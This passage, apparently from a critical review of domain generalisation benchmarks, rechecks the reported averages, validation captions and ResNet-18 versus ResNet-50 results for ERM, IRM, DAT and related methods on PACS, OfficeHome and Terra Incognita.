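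The choice of version also affects Wang and colleagues' claim that, with Colored MNIST left out, their methods, MAT and LDAT, improve on ERM and the other published methods do not. Over PACS, OfficeHome and NICO, MAT averages 73.7% and LDAT 72.7%. With the later NICO figures, RSC would average 73.3% and ERM 72.3%, so RSC would beat ERM and LDAT and come within 0.4 percentage points of MAT.

They also say that AT is worse than ERM on average. This is true if one leaves out VLCS, Colored MNIST or both, but over all five datasets the entries in their table average 63.9% for both methods. (The table prints 64.3% for AT, which doesn't match its own entries.)

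Xin and colleagues say that they used training-domain validation on PACS, but in their appendix, the results that match the main table appear under the caption "Test domain validation (Oracle)".

| PACS test domain | ERM | UAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 80.5 ± 0.8% | 79.9 ± 0.6% | 80.0 ± 0.3% |
| Cartoons | 74.2 ± 0.5% | 74.7 ± 0.8% | 77.6 ± 0.8% |
| Photographs | 94.7 ± 0.5% | 92.6 ± 0.4% | 92.6 ± 0.9% |
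| Sketches | 72.9 ± 2.1% | 75.5 ± 2.1% | 77.6 ± 0.5% |
| Average | 80.6 ± 0.6% | 80.7 ± 0.4% | 82.0 ± 0.1% |

The two captions may be swapped, since the matching tables for Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita put training-domain validation first. If the captions are correct, DAT's 82.0% is an oracle figure, and the main table compares it with an ERM figure that Ye and colleagues obtained without test data.

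In the appendix table, where both methods were treated the same way, DAT leads ERM by 1.4 points, or about 2.3 combined standard errors. This is DAT's strongest result on photographs and drawings, though it is still short of the usual threshold. The gain comes from tests on cartoons and sketches. When Xin and colleagues trained on one domain at a time, DAT did better after training on sketches and cartoons, perhaps because of their plain shared backgrounds. That explanation does not carry over to this table, where DAT trails ERM by 2.1 points when tested on photographs, even though the training data then include both sketches and cartoons.

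### Larger networks and newer evidence

These networks are small by 2026 standards, so their absolute accuracies are mainly of historical interest. A larger network could also change the ranking of the methods. A limited check is possible because Ye and colleagues used ResNet-18 and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 on the same datasets. Both sets of figures use training-domain validation.

| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | IRM minus ERM, ResNet-18 | IRM minus ERM, ResNet-50 |
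|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 ± 0.0% | 85.7 ± 0.5% | −0.4 ± 0.3 | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| OfficeHome | 63.3 ± 0.2% | 67.5 ± 0.5% | −0.3 ± 0.3 | −0.9 ± 1.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 ± 0.9% | 47.2 ± 0.4% | −0.6 ± 2.0 | +0.7 ± 0.8 |

ERM gains more than four points on every dataset. The two studies also differ in data augmentation and other details, so network size may not account for the whole gain. But it is far larger than the best improvement over ERM by a specialised method with ResNet-18, which was 1.3 points, for RSC on PACS. IRM's position relative to ERM hardly changes. At least under diversity shift, a user with a limited budget would probably benefit more from a stronger pretrained network than from either kind of penalty.

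Pretraining also makes diversity shift harder to test. Ye and colleagues could avoid the overlap between NICO and ImageNet by training from scratch. But when a model is pretrained on a large share of the web's images, it is hard to find a drawing style missing from its pretraining data. The model may score well on sketches only because that data included them, even if the labelled training domains contain none.

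Correlation shift is harder to remove, because the labelled data used to adapt the model can contain the spurious correlation. In text experiments that Grunenwald and colleagues published in 2026, ERM still relied on planted spurious correlations even though the features came from a fixed language model, and IRM beat ERM whenever the test data reversed those correlations.
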